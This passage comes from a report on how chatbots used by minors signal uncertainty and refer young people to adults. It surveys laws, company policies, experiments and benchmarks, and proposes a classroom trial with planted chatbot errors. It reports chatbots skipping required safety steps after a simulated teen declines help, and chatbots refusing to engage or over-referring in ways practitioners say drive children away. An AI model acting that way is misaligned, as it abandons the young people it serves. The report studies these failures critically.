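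Privacy also matters to young people in practice. In the Australian study, 69% of students wanted an online-safety chatbot to be strictly anonymous, and only 10% didn't. A chatbot can add a referral to its answer and still keep the student anonymous, because the student decides whether to follow it. Withholding the answer puts pressure on the student, and notifying a parent takes the decision away. Both need a stronger justification than a suggestion does, such as immediate danger. That justification can be weaker for a 13-year-old than for a 17-year-old.

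Frequent referrals may also become less effective. If a chatbot recommends a counsellor after every complaint about a sister, a teenager will probably learn to skip the last line, as people do with disclaimers. Worse, they may stop mentioning anything that prompts a referral. Practitioners thought the wording alone could have this effect. One expected that hearing about "mandatory reporters", school staff legally required to report suspected abuse, would "terrify a kid". Another said that children who play down what is happening to them "will run away" from words like abuse. A 14-year-old who believes she is in a loving relationship is unlikely to ring a sexual assault hotline.

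The obvious remedy is to make referrals rarer and more specific. Many of the practitioners also wanted chatbots to ask questions before giving advice, so that the advice would fit the user. A chatbot can word a referral gently without hiding the consequences. A student who confides in a teacher and only then learns that the teacher must report it may not confide in anyone again. The chatbot could explain beforehand what the teacher would have to do and why, and also mention a confidential service.

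Practitioners disliked chatbots sending young users elsewhere by simply refusing to engage. One said that for a child who already feels alone, a refusal reinforces the idea that "you can never reach out for any type of support".

Mock and colleagues compared copies of the same conversation in which the simulated teenager either accepted or declined outside help. Declining raised failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points without the extra instructions, but by only 1.6 points with them. When chatbots skipped a required step, the reason in their saved reasoning was nearly always that the teenager had refused. One chatbot wrote that it "doesn't want to push counseling immediately since user already declined it".

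It is polite for a chatbot to accept a student's refusal to see a maths tutor. When someone may be in danger, the chatbot should find out why they are refusing help. Zuromski and colleagues point to research, not involving chatbots, in which identifying and gently challenging people's specific obstacles to getting help showed promise in increasing the use of crisis services. A teenager who won't call a helpline because "they'll tell my mum" needs accurate information about confidentiality rather than the same number again. Whether chatbots can do this well is unknown.

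### Where the case is strongest and weakest

The case for referral is strongest when a child's health or safety is at risk, because a wrong answer can do lasting harm and a person can examine, treat or protect the child. Not every health question needs a referral. A 15-year-old who asks why muscles ache after a run needs an explanation and a note on which symptoms would justify seeing a doctor. In an emergency, the chatbot should direct the teenager to immediate help and keep talking until they have it. Zuromski and colleagues want researchers to test a *warm handoff*, in which the chatbot connects the young person directly to a human counsellor instead of giving them a number. Young people would then not have to make contact themselves, the step at which many people seem to stop, but someone would have to decide what happens when no counsellor is free.

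The case for referral is weakest for everyday personal decisions, such as whether to leave the football team or how to reply to a friend's message. There is often no expert on these, mistakes are usually reversible, and making the choice is part of growing up. A parent may know the teenager better than any chatbot, but may also dismiss the problem, as parents tended to in the dating-advice experiment. The chatbot can help the teenager think the decision through and reserve referrals for choices that are hard to undo, such as leaving school, or for signs that someone is pressuring them.

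Schoolwork contains both kinds of question. Only the teacher knows what Friday's test will include or how much help the rules allow, so the chatbot should send those questions to the teacher even if it has a confident guess. It can explain the physics of the car on the bend, but the drafted question is still worth adding because the rest of the class heard the same lesson.

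## What laws, official standards and company policies ask of chatbots used by minors

Most rules on chatbots used by minors deal with harmful content or with making sure children know they are talking to a machine. As of early December 2026, few call for chatbots to signal that an answer may be wrong. More call for chatbots to refer young users to people, but mainly when the user is in distress. Neither kind of rule does much to help a student who wants to know whether a car on a bend is accelerating, or what Friday's test will cover.

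### Knowing that it is an AI

Telling users that they are talking to an AI doesn't warn them that its answers may be wrong. People trust a calculator even though they know it isn't a person. Such a notice can even raise students' trust, as a simple label did among the high-school students in Henan.

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires notices of this kind. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must tell any user it knows to be a minor that they are talking to an AI. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law doesn't require the chatbot to answer factual questions correctly.

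New York has required similar reminders for users of all ages since November 2025. Since August 2026, article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious.

Companies have built the same message into their products for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for 13- to 17-year-olds with cues that consistently identify ChatGPT as AI. Google's safeguards for under-18s, which users can't turn off, keep Gemini from claiming to be human or acting like a companion, according to Google's *6 takeaways from our “Growing Up in the Digital Age” Summit*. Such features may stop lonely teenagers from treating a chatbot as a friend, but they don't help students notice when it gives a wrong answer, for example about acceleration.

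### What chatbots must do about wrong answers

In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets safety standards for AI products used in schools and colleges. Under the heading of manipulation, the department expects products not to portray "absolute, or unjustified confidence". This is close to a rule on uncertainty, because a supplier has to measure how often its product is right to know which confidence is unjustified. But it restricts only the tone of an answer and doesn't require a visible warning, so a product could arguably comply while giving a wrong answer in a neutral tone. In the experiment on opening phrases, people relied on neutral answers as often as on those that began "I'm fairly sure".

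Another of the department's standards may make hedging less effective. Developers should avoid I-statements such as "I think" so that pupils don't see the product as a person, which presumably rules out "I'm not sure" as well. In the 2023 experiment on medical questions, only first-person hedges, not impersonal ones such as "It's unclear", clearly improved adults' answers. The department has good reason not to want a chatbot to sound like a person to a 9-year-old, but nobody seems to have tested whether children take impersonal hedges seriously.

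OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks them to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. This is OpenAI's main rule on uncertainty, and it applies to users of all ages. The document ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a confident wrong answer. Ranking a hedged right answer below a confident one discourages models from hedging everything.

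In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for 13- to 17-year-olds to its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) summarises them as four commitments: put safety first, promote real-world support, treat teenagers like teenagers, and be transparent by setting clear expectations. The announcement ties the extra care to risky subjects, such as self-harm, dangerous substances and body image, rather than to the chance of an error. Setting clear expectations could still include admitting that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

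The most explicit request for warnings to minors came from the American Psychological Association, a professional body with no power to enforce it. In a June 2025 health advisory, the association asked developers whose products give young people health information to ensure that the information is accurate or to warn users repeatedly that it may not be. It also asked them to remind users to check with a person, such as a school counsellor or paediatrician. UNICEF asks governments and businesses more generally for transparency and accountability in its guidance on AI and children, which reached its third version in December 2025 and also has no legal force.

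Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, warned them more bluntly in a notice on its chats that the character was not a real person and that they should treat everything it said as fiction. That warning suits role-play but is little help to a student who asks a physics question. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

### Google's automatic check for teenagers

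Google gave teenagers a more specific signal than any of these when it opened its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, to them in 2023. It set a checking feature to run automatically the first time a teenager asked a factual question. Google's reason, given in *How we’ve created a helpful and responsible Bard experience for teens*, was that many people, including teenagers, aren't always aware that chatbots make things up.

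The double-check feature compared statements in the answer with Google Search results. Google explained in 2024 that a green highlight meant Search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, while orange meant it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant. Statements had no highlight if the feature had too little information to evaluate them or if they weren't meant as facts.

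On the physics homework, the sentence about a change of direction would probably have turned green. A prediction about Friday's test might have turned orange or stayed plain, and a student could easily have assumed that plain text was safe to trust. A common textbook mistake might also have turned green, because the colour showed agreement with the web rather than accuracy.

Google appears to have dropped the double-check feature in 2026. In May, Google was still asking parents to teach their children to use it. In its August advice to parents, Google still warned that Gemini can "hallucinate" but no longer mentioned double-check. By October, the feature's help page had become *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, which covers only links to sources and related content. Some answers have no links. When there is one, the student has to open and read it to find a contradiction that an orange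 highlight might have shown at a glance.

For children under 13, Google leaves much of the warning about Gemini to parents. Parents have to switch it on before the child can use it, and Google asks them to help the child think critically about Gemini's answers.

### When a chatbot should point to a person

The Department for Education's clearest rule on referral is for pupils in distress. If a product detects signs such as a mention of self-harm, a spike in night-time use or the phrase "no one will help", its reply should always direct the pupil to human help. That help can come from teachers, family, peers or crisis services, so a product needn't refer a child to family if home is unsafe. The product should also raise serious concerns with the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection.

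The Education Secretary, Bridget Phillipson, told a summit that the standards "make sure pupils are directed to human support" when they need it (*DfE updates AI safety expectations for schools*, Education Business, 2026). The standards can't guarantee this when a product fails to recognise a pupil's distress, and the chatbots that Mock and colleagues tested missed about half of the indirect signs of suicide risk.

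The department also suggests the message "Consider asking a classmate or teacher about this" for everyday use. It is meant to remind pupils that AI can't replace human relationships, so a product could show it whether or not the answer is doubtful. It would be good advice about Friday's test if the student asked the teacher, but a classmate may have asked the same chatbot.

OpenAI instructs ChatGPT to encourage teenage users to seek real-world support, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. If a teenager is in imminent danger, ChatGPT should urge them to contact emergency services or a crisis line. But for schoolwork, when a student seems to want a shortcut, ChatGPT for Teens can redirect them to Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving the solution. This may well help the student learn, but none of the learning features in the launch announcement directs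 students to a teacher. OpenAI presents the product as help for times when no one else is available.

In April 2025, Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* both warned that Gemini "will make mistakes" and advised readers to talk to a trusted adult if they needed help or something didn't seem right. But students would have to look for that page, and they couldn't learn from it which answers to doubt.

Meta announced in August 2025 that it was training its chatbots to send teenagers to expert resources instead of discussing self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that a New Mexico court ordered the company in August to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some that involve chatbots.

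California's law requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. These figures won't measure how many users followed the referrals, which researchers most need to know.

Some companies also alert parents. OpenAI sends safety notifications in limited situations to parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. Parents can't read the conversations, and either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Schenck (2026) reported in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* that Gemini had no such alerts in November 2026, although Google appeared to be building them for conversations about self-harm.

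### The main documents compared

| Document and status | Whom it binds | On uncertainty | On referral | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 243; law, in force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | No duty to signal possible errors; requires AI notices | Crisis services for users who express suicidal thoughts | Injured users can sue; operators report yearly from July 2027 |
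| EU AI Act, article 50; law, applies since August 2026 | Companies that provide chatbots in the EU | No duty to signal possible errors; requires an AI notice | None | National authorities |
| Department for Education standards; guidance, updated January 2026 | No one directly; mainly for suppliers to schools in England | No "unjustified confidence" | Always to human help when a pupil is in distress | Suppliers are responsible for assurance |
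| APA health advisory; professional guidance, June 2025 | No one | Repeated warnings where health information may be inaccurate | Reminders to consult a person about health | No one |
| OpenAI's Model Spec; company policy, under-18 principles added December 2025 | OpenAI's own models | Express uncertainty, for all ages | Real-world support; emergency services if danger is imminent | OpenAI |
| Google's advice to parents of under-13s; August 2026 | No one | Gemini can present false information as fact | Children shouldn't use Gemini to discuss personal problems | No one |

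The English standards are guidance, although meeting them could help suppliers comply with data protection and online safety laws. What they mean in practice is still unsettled. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined examples for a resource that will illustrate the standards.

OpenAI tests its models against its standards for teenagers and has begun to publish the results. The published tests cover sensitive subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence, so a model could pass them all and still give confident but wrong answers about a school topic such as acceleration.

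### How a system decides that a user is a minor

Special treatment for minors depends on knowing which users are minors. California's rule on three-hour reminders applies only to users the operator knows to be minors, so it doesn't cover minors the operator hasn't identified. A second California law, Assembly Bill 1043, would narrow this gap. As signed in 2025, it is due to require operating systems to pass a user's age bracket to apps from January 2027.

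Asking for a date of birth is the simplest way to check age, but a child can enter a false one. ChatGPT therefore also predicts age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may consider the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use it and how long the account has existed. If it predicts that an eligible user is under 18, it moves them into ChatGPT for Teens, even if they gave an adult's date of birth. When it isn't confident, it defaults to the safer experience, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). Google also estimates age. It began with a small set of US users in 2025 (Brooks, 2025, *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens*), and its system reached Canada in 2026 (Blake, 2026, *Google Starts Using AI in Canada to Flag Under-18 Accounts*).

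These systems make two kinds of mistake, and reducing one usually increases the other. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors.

| Setting | Minors treated as minors | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as a minor only when fairly sure | 80 | 20 | 18 |
| Treat as a minor when in doubt | 95 | 5 | 90 |

The second setting protects 15 more minors but restricts 72 more adults, so nearly half of the accounts in teen mode belong to adults. Those adults can leave teen mode by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many users resent having to give more personal details because the system misjudged them.

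A minor whom the system misclassifies as an adult is harder to help. The age category appears in the account settings, but a 15-year-old has little reason to look there and may prefer the adult version. Gemini's extra filters for minors apply when a minor is signed in to their own Google account, so a child who borrows a parent's tablet may not have those filters.

Some companies keep minors out. Anthropic, for example, has reserved its Claude app for adults, and in July 2026 it launched Claude for Teachers for verified US educators, according to SmarterArticles' *Google Gemini in Classrooms* (2026). In August, Google turned Gemini on by default in Google Classroom for students of all ages. In November, it announced that Gemini and Google Search would be off for school accounts until schools turned them on, according to Constantin's *Google will switch off Gemini for school students unless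 schools opt in* (2026). The change will start in the United States, but Google had set no date for it, according to CNA's *Google turns off AI for schoolchildren by default* (2026). Such policies control who can use a chatbot through an official account, but a student whose school leaves Gemini off can still ask another chatbot at home and get the same signals it gives adults.

### The case for giving everyone the same signals

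If only teenagers' accounts showed uncertainty signals, 5 or 20 of the 100 minors in the example would miss them, depending on the setting. Showing the signals on every account would reach all 100 and take little away from adults. A 30-year-old whom the system mistakes for a teenager loses something when it blocks violent fiction, but a well-placed warning about a doubtful medicine dose is useful at any age. Most of the experiments in which people accepted a chatbot's wrong answers tested adults, so there is no reason to reserve the signals for children. A company can also warn everyone without analysing when and what they type.

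Adolescents may need different wording from adults because, in the mushroom experiment, they seemed less sensitive to how little they knew. The APA also favours more protection for younger users. But the current systems distinguish only between people over and under 18. Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* found no difference between Gemini's responses to younger and older teenagers, so a system that treats minors separately may still not suit a 13-year-old.

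Referrals depend more on who the user is. "Ask your teacher" is useless to most 40-year-olds, and "tell an adult you trust" would sound odd to them. Often the conversation gives enough information to choose a referral. A user who mentions Friday's test can be referred to their teacher, even if they are an adult taking evening classes. The system needs a good estimate of age mainly when age determines where to refer the user, for example when a child's disclosure of abuse calls for child protection services.

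### Which requirements rest on evidence from minors

Pupils had some influence on the English standards. The slides in *Generative AI in Education* (2026) list a literature review, interviews with experts and school discussions with more than 1,000 pupils. Such discussions can show what pupils want from a chatbot, but not whether pupils who are told "Consider asking a classmate or teacher" do so.

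OpenAI cites research on how teenagers differ from adults in risk perception, impulse control, peer influence and emotional regulation. That research is a reasonable basis for caution about viral challenges, but it doesn't establish that a chatbot needs to signal uncertainty differently to a 15-year-old than to a 25-year-old.

The APA's advisory states that adolescents are less likely than adults to question the accuracy of what a chatbot tells them. That may be true, but there is little direct evidence for it. No published experiment seems to have given both age groups the same wrong chatbot answers and compared how many each accepted. The closest test of warning minors that a chatbot can be wrong was the popup in the Tokyo classroom. The test took place months after the APA had asked for repeated warnings, and its chatbot, Maddox the fox, made no mistakes for the students to catch.

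The rules on crisis referrals respond more to particular tragedies than to trial evidence. Phillipson cited "high profile cases" linking chatbots to self-harm. When a child's life may be in danger, officials have good reason to act before researchers have measured how many young people follow a referral. Urgency is a weaker justification for California's break reminders, and no trial with minors appears to support showing them every three hours rather than every hour.

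## How to test whether warnings and referrals help

In a fuller test than the Tokyo trial, researchers would give teenagers a chatbot that is sometimes wrong and a teacher who sometimes disagrees with it. They would then record whom the teenagers believe, whom they ask and what they remember.

### The closest experiment so far

González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, came closest to running such a test, using a talking robot. Forty Swedish high-school students, 17.7 years old on average, answered eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits. After each answer, the robot gave its own answer with four arguments for it, and the student answered again. The robot argued for the right answer on six questions and the wrong one on two.

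The students and the robot initially disagreed 139 times. The students switched to the robot's answer in 83 of the 94 disagreements where it was right (88%) and in 34 of the 45 where it was wrong (76%). Their discernment was therefore only 13 points, although the robot's wrong answers were on the easiest questions. The students couldn't tell which answers to reject, yet they afterwards estimated that the robot had been right about 78% of the time, close to the true 75%.

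On four of the questions, the researchers also varied how sure the robot seemed, through its wording, pauses and facial expressions. Students who disagreed with it switched to its answer 94% of the time when it seemed certain, 83% when it seemed neutral and 71% when it seemed uncertain. The robot was right on all four questions, so seeming uncertain only made students less likely to accept right answers. We can't tell from this experiment whether it would also have made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

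### The proposed experiment

A fuller experiment could have pupils aged 13 to 17 each answer 16 yes-or-no questions on a school computer. Eight questions are about physics, and eight are about the course at an invented school, such as whether its test counts a change of direction as acceleration. For each question, the pupil first gives a percentage for how likely "yes" is. The chatbot's answer and a teacher's answer then appear one after the other, in random order, each with a short explanation. The pupil updates the percentage after each answer and finally chooses yes or no.

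The chatbot and the teacher disagree on 12 of the 16 questions. Each is right in six of these disputes, three in each subject. Both are right on the other four questions, so pupils don't come to expect a dispute every time. A pupil who always sides with the same source gets half the disputes right and has zero discernment. Pupils aren't told the right answers until the end, because they would learn from earlier feedback which source to doubt, as participants did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

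For each question, researchers write one right explanation and one wrong one. Half of the pupils see the right explanation under the chatbot's name and the wrong one under the teacher's, and the other half see the reverse. Better wording then can't explain a preference for the chatbot. Because the answers are prewritten, every pupil also sees comparable errors, but pupils can't argue with the chatbot as they could at home.

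A computer assigns each pupil at random to one of four groups, which differ in a line under some of the chatbot's answers.

| Group | Line under the chatbot's answer about the car on the bend |
|---|---|
| Control | "Take your time with this question." |
| Warning | "I'm not sure about this. Check whether a change of direction counts." |
| Referral | "Ms Reed at the help desk can go through this question with you." |
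| Warning and referral | Both of the lines above |

The warning line appears under four of the chatbot's six wrong answers and one of its ten right ones, so it is selective but imperfect. The control group sees a neutral line under the same five answers, much as the control group in Tokyo saw a neutral popup. The neutral line may also make pupils examine those answers more closely, in which case the comparison would slightly understate the warning's effect.

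Ms Reed is a real science teacher who sits in the room and knows the right answers. Every pupil hears about the help desk at the start, so the referral adds only a reminder at a point when it might be useful.

Researchers should first try out the questions and the wording on other pupils. When Jones and colleagues tested their 30 questions on 90 undergraduates, the share who answered correctly ranged from 19% to 88%, depending on the question. González-Oliveras and colleagues had 59 university students rate short clips of their robot, and the students rated even the "uncertain" version as only slightly unsure. If pupils don't notice any doubt in a warning, the experiment won't test the effect of warnings.

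Pupils also have to believe that the answers came from a chatbot and a teacher. Lourenco and colleagues made their invented advisers more convincing by asking participants to recommend a chest and have their picture taken for future players. Afterwards they checked that participants remembered both advisers. A similar question at the end of this test would show how many pupils doubted the teacher was real.

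### What to measure

| Outcome | How researchers record it |
|---|---|
| Discernment | Share of the chatbot's right answers the pupil chooses in disputes, minus the share of its wrong ones |
| Right answers rejected | Disputes in which the chatbot is right and the pupil chooses the teacher's answer |
| Weight of advice | How far the pupil's percentage moves towards the chatbot's answer |
| Checking | Whether the pupil opens a textbook page or the invented school's course sheet |
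| Contact with an adult | A log at the help desk, and a count by pupils' own teachers over the following week |
| Learning | New questions on the same ideas a week later, without the chatbot |

An average over all the answers could hide the effect of the advice. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports on 370 university students, 25 years old on average, who judged job applicants with advice from an AI or a person. They were right in 68.2% of judgements without advice, 72.7% with correct advice and 57.6% with incorrect advice. Overall, performance with and without advice didn't differ significantly. Yazan and colleagues also found that trusting a chatbot helped adults when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

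Tests should count rejected correct answers separately from accepted wrong ones, because they can be the more common mistake. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) classified 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT on a quiz. Students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 46 conversations, and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in 13. Students presumably saw far more correct suggestions than incorrect ones, so these counts don't show which kind they handled worse. But a study that measured only overreliance would have missed the 46 cases.

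Weight of advice is hard to measure with yes-or-no questions, because a pupil who already thinks "yes" can't move towards a chatbot's "yes". *Algorithm, expert, or both?* avoided this by showing people advice only when it differed from their first answer, but pupils tested that way would soon learn that any advice meant their answer was wrong, or at least disputed. Asking for percentages, as Zhang's experiment with undergraduates did, avoids the problem because a pupil who leans towards "yes" can still become surer. This gives a clear measure only when the chatbot's answer comes before the teacher's.

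Researchers can record checking as it happens, but they need to record the reasons for it as well as the number of checks. In *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026), researchers watched children respond to an AI's suggestion in a game. In 11 usable sessions, one child accepted the suggestion, three looked for evidence and five questioned it. Some of those five pointed to evidence, while others just disagreed. A one-line box asking "What made you change your answer?" would help researchers tell these responses apart.

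With the help-desk log, researchers don't have to rely on what pupils say they did, but asking a teacher ten steps away is easier than asking one after class. Pupils could therefore take home one more question, which the chatbot has answered correctly, with their group's line below the answer. Their own teachers would count the pupils who came to ask about it. Researchers should also book a spare lesson for the test a week later, because many of the final tests in the Tokyo trial didn't take place when classes were cancelled.

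### How many pupils

Suppose pupils in the control group accept 50% of the chatbot's wrong answers and a warning cuts this to 40%. A small trial could easily miss the difference by chance. *Power* is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. The *5% level* means that if the warning did nothing, the test would still report a difference in one trial in 20. For one response per pupil, the number needed in each group is:

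n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The term in square brackets is the variation expected in the two groups' responses, and the denominator is the square of the difference to be detected. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of pupils needed.

The formula assumes that one pupil's response reveals nothing about another's. If whole classes receive the same version, this is no longer true, because classmates share a teacher and talk to each other. The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in responses that lies between classes rather than within them. With classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the *design effect*, the factor by which the trial has to grow, is:

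1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2

Multiplying 385 by 2.2 gives about 847 pupils, or 34 classes, in each group.

| What the trial should detect | Pupils per group | Pupils in all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 50% to 40%, randomising pupils | 385 | 1,540 |
| Fall from 50% to 40%, randomising classes of 25 | About 847 | About 3,400 |
| Fall from 50% to 45%, randomising pupils | 1,562 | 6,248 |
| A referral changing the warning's effect by 10 points, randomising pupils | About 770 | About 3,080 |

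Randomising pupils within each class, as the Tokyo trial did, takes fewer pupils than randomising whole classes for the same precision. Neighbours may notice that their screens differ, so pupils should work without talking. Randomising whole classes makes sense only if the class has to receive a feature together, for example if the teacher introduces it.

With four groups of 385, researchers can also compare all 770 pupils who saw warnings with the 770 who didn't. They could then detect a fall of about 7 points, if warnings work about equally well with and without referrals.

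Each pupil responds to six wrong answers, so about 160 pupils per group would be enough if those responses had a correlation of 0.3. But it would be unwise to cut the trial to that size before anyone has measured the correlation. In Yazan and colleagues' statistical model of responses to wrong answers, questions varied more than three times as much as participants (3.46 against 1.04), apparently because one question was especially hard. Drawing each pupil's 16 questions from a bank of 60 or more would keep one unusual question from determining the result.

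The trial should recruit about 1,800 pupils to allow for 15% absence. In the Tokyo trial, 18 of 270 participants were absent, and seven of the 47 students who registered for the robot experiment didn't come.

### Planting errors with minors

A parent or guardian gives written *consent*, and the pupil gives *assent*, the agreement of someone too young to consent legally. Pupils should be able to refuse or stop without it affecting their marks. An ethics board should approve the plan before anyone takes part.

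Telling pupils beforehand that the chatbot will make mistakes would give all four groups a blanket warning, including the control group. Researchers can instead explain everything to parents in advance, and ask pupils to agree that one detail will be held back until the end of the lesson. Jones and colleagues used a similar consent form with undergraduates. It disclosed that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation afterwards.

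Hidden errors have been used with children before, in chatbot-building workshops run by Ozturk and colleagues. When a learner's instructions to the chatbot were poor, the software secretly rewrote some replies to be fluent but false. Learners, aged 8 to 18, couldn't turn this off. The research participants had their parents' consent and had given their own assent, but all the children did the same activities whether or not they had consent, so some without it may also have seen false replies. In the proposed experiment, pupils without consent should get a version with no planted errors.

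The experiment should use harmless topics, such as whether a car on a bend is accelerating, because a pupil who believes a wrong dose of medicine might act on it that evening. This limits what the experiment can show, since pupils may heed a warning about medicine more than one about physics. Researchers could still study health questions by having the chatbot give only correct answers and measuring whether a warning makes pupils reject good advice.

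Pupils should get the corrections before they leave the room, with an explanation of why each wrong answer was wrong. This weakens the test of learning a week later, because all four groups will have heard the right answers. That test will measure what remains after the correction, including any errors pupils still make. The teacher in the disputes also needs protection, so it should be someone from another school who has agreed to have wrong answers attributed to them. Pupils should hear that the researchers wrote those answers.

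### Audits with simulated teenagers

An audit tests the chatbot instead of the pupil. Researchers open an account registered to a 15-year-old, ask several hundred questions with known answers and count how often a warning appears beside right and wrong answers. They can then compare a real product with the rates assumed in the experiment above, where a warning marks four in six wrong answers and one in ten right answers.

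Common Sense Media came close to such a test in July 2026, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). Its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches with settings for 11- and 15-year-olds, and found that Google's AI features gave correct and incorrect answers with similar confidence. Google objected that the queries were contrived and said it couldn't reproduce the findings. Axios notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense Media says these funders have no role in its testing.

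Disputes like this are easier to settle if auditors publish their questions and methods. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an example in its trial benchmark on US adolescents' mental health. It records the models, dates, settings and prompts, averages three runs, and tests how far the automatic scorer's errors could change the result.

Auditors often use a language model to play the teenager in longer conversations. They can then repeat the same conversation with and without a referral, but the model can't predict what a real teenager would do next. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), real pupils answered 68.7% of test questions correctly, while the models imitating them answered nearly all correctly. More capable models imitated pupils less accurately. A model playing a pupil will reject a wrong answer about the car by using physics the real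 pupil hasn't learned.

The simulated pupil must also keep its wrong belief during the conversation, *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) argues, since a real pupil doesn't drop a misconception at the first hint. Simulated users may also be too easily pleased. When *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people, the simulated users consistently gave more positive feedback.

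Real students are also less cooperative. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,490 tutoring chats from schools, universities and research datasets. The benchmarks assumed that students would follow the tutor's guiding questions, but students using real products often ignored them and asked their own. So a simulated teenager's reply of "Good idea, I'll ask my teacher" is not evidence that real teenagers would ask a teacher.

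### What current benchmarks score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tests that lets researchers compare models. Several now cover children's safety, and at least one, KORA, scores both uncertainty and referral. KORA simulates conversations with children aged 7 to 9, 10 to 12 and 13 to 17, covering 26 kinds of risk. Across these risks, it also records model behaviours including "human redirection" (suggesting a parent, teacher or other trusted adult) and "epistemic humility" (admitting uncertainty or encouraging the child to check).

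Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that human redirection accounted for 77% of the differences in the models' overall safety scores, and epistemic humility for 31%. This doesn't establish that referrals or hedges make children safer. The scores for these habits and for safety came from the same simulated conversations, and a scorer who considers a referral the safe reply will produce a strong link between referrals and safety scores. The habit scores also depend on frequency, so a model that hedged every answer would score high on epistemic humility.

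Other benchmarks cover referral more than uncertainty. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model deepens a child's emotional dependence on it or points the child to human support. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) scores whether a reply to a 7- to 11-year-old suggests an adult who suits the situation. Of 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing harm, about a quarter recommended an unsuitable parent or relative, and only 31% clearly suggested an adult who wasn't involved. A simple count of referrals would have given credit for both kinds of reply.

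*MinorBench* measures whether models refuse unsuitable requests from children. A model could score well without ever expressing uncertainty or referring the child to a person.

Scores also depend heavily on whether the model is told the user's age. Telling models that the user was a child of a certain age raised KORA's scores by an average of 26 points. Auditors should test each product with and without that information, because a real teenager may never mention their age. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), which tested 13 models on invented scenarios, cautions that its scores don't establish that a model is suitable for adolescents to use unsupervised.

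### Trials inside products and over a school year

A company could randomise warnings and referrals among its real teenage users, though every group should keep its crisis referrals. With 100,000 teenagers in each group, it could detect a change of about 0.6 percentage points in how often they opened a source or tapped a referral. It couldn't see whether they then spoke to a teacher, and it would know which answers were wrong only if people had checked a sample of them. Herlin points out that only AI companies can see how children use their products, so outsiders would depend on the company to publish the results. If the company publicly registered its outcome measures before the trial, an unwelcome result would be harder to hide.

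A single lesson also can't show whether pupils get used to warnings or start taking more questions to adults. Researchers could give different schools different versions of the chatbot for a year. Once a week, they could message pupils about the last thing they wanted to know, asking what subject it was and everyone they asked, in order. Randomising schools requires many more pupils. With 200 pupils per school and the same intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is nearly 11, and each group needs about 22 schools. Without randomisation, the weekly messages could still show whether pupils were asking adults less, but not whether the chatbot was the reason.

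### Asking children how much they trust AI

Most questionnaires about trust in technology were designed for adults. *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?* (Ragone, Buono and colleagues, 2026) adapted one for 289 pupils aged 9 to 11 at an Italian primary school. Children had found the word "machines" hard to interpret, so the researchers used examples such as Alexa. Even then, the pupils' answers weren't very consistent across the scale's questions. *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures this consistency, was 0.60, and researchers usually want at least 0.70.

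Ragone and colleagues then wrote a new questionnaire, the K-AI Trust scale, and gave it to 85 of the pupils after they had asked ChatGPT some maths questions aloud. Alpha was 0.46 for the original 11 questions. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers reversed the scoring of two questions, and to 0.70 when they dropped three. The scale is promising, but the sample was small, came from one school and was younger than the pupils in the proposed experiment. Qiu and colleagues did study teenagers, but they used a general 12-item scale of trust in computers.

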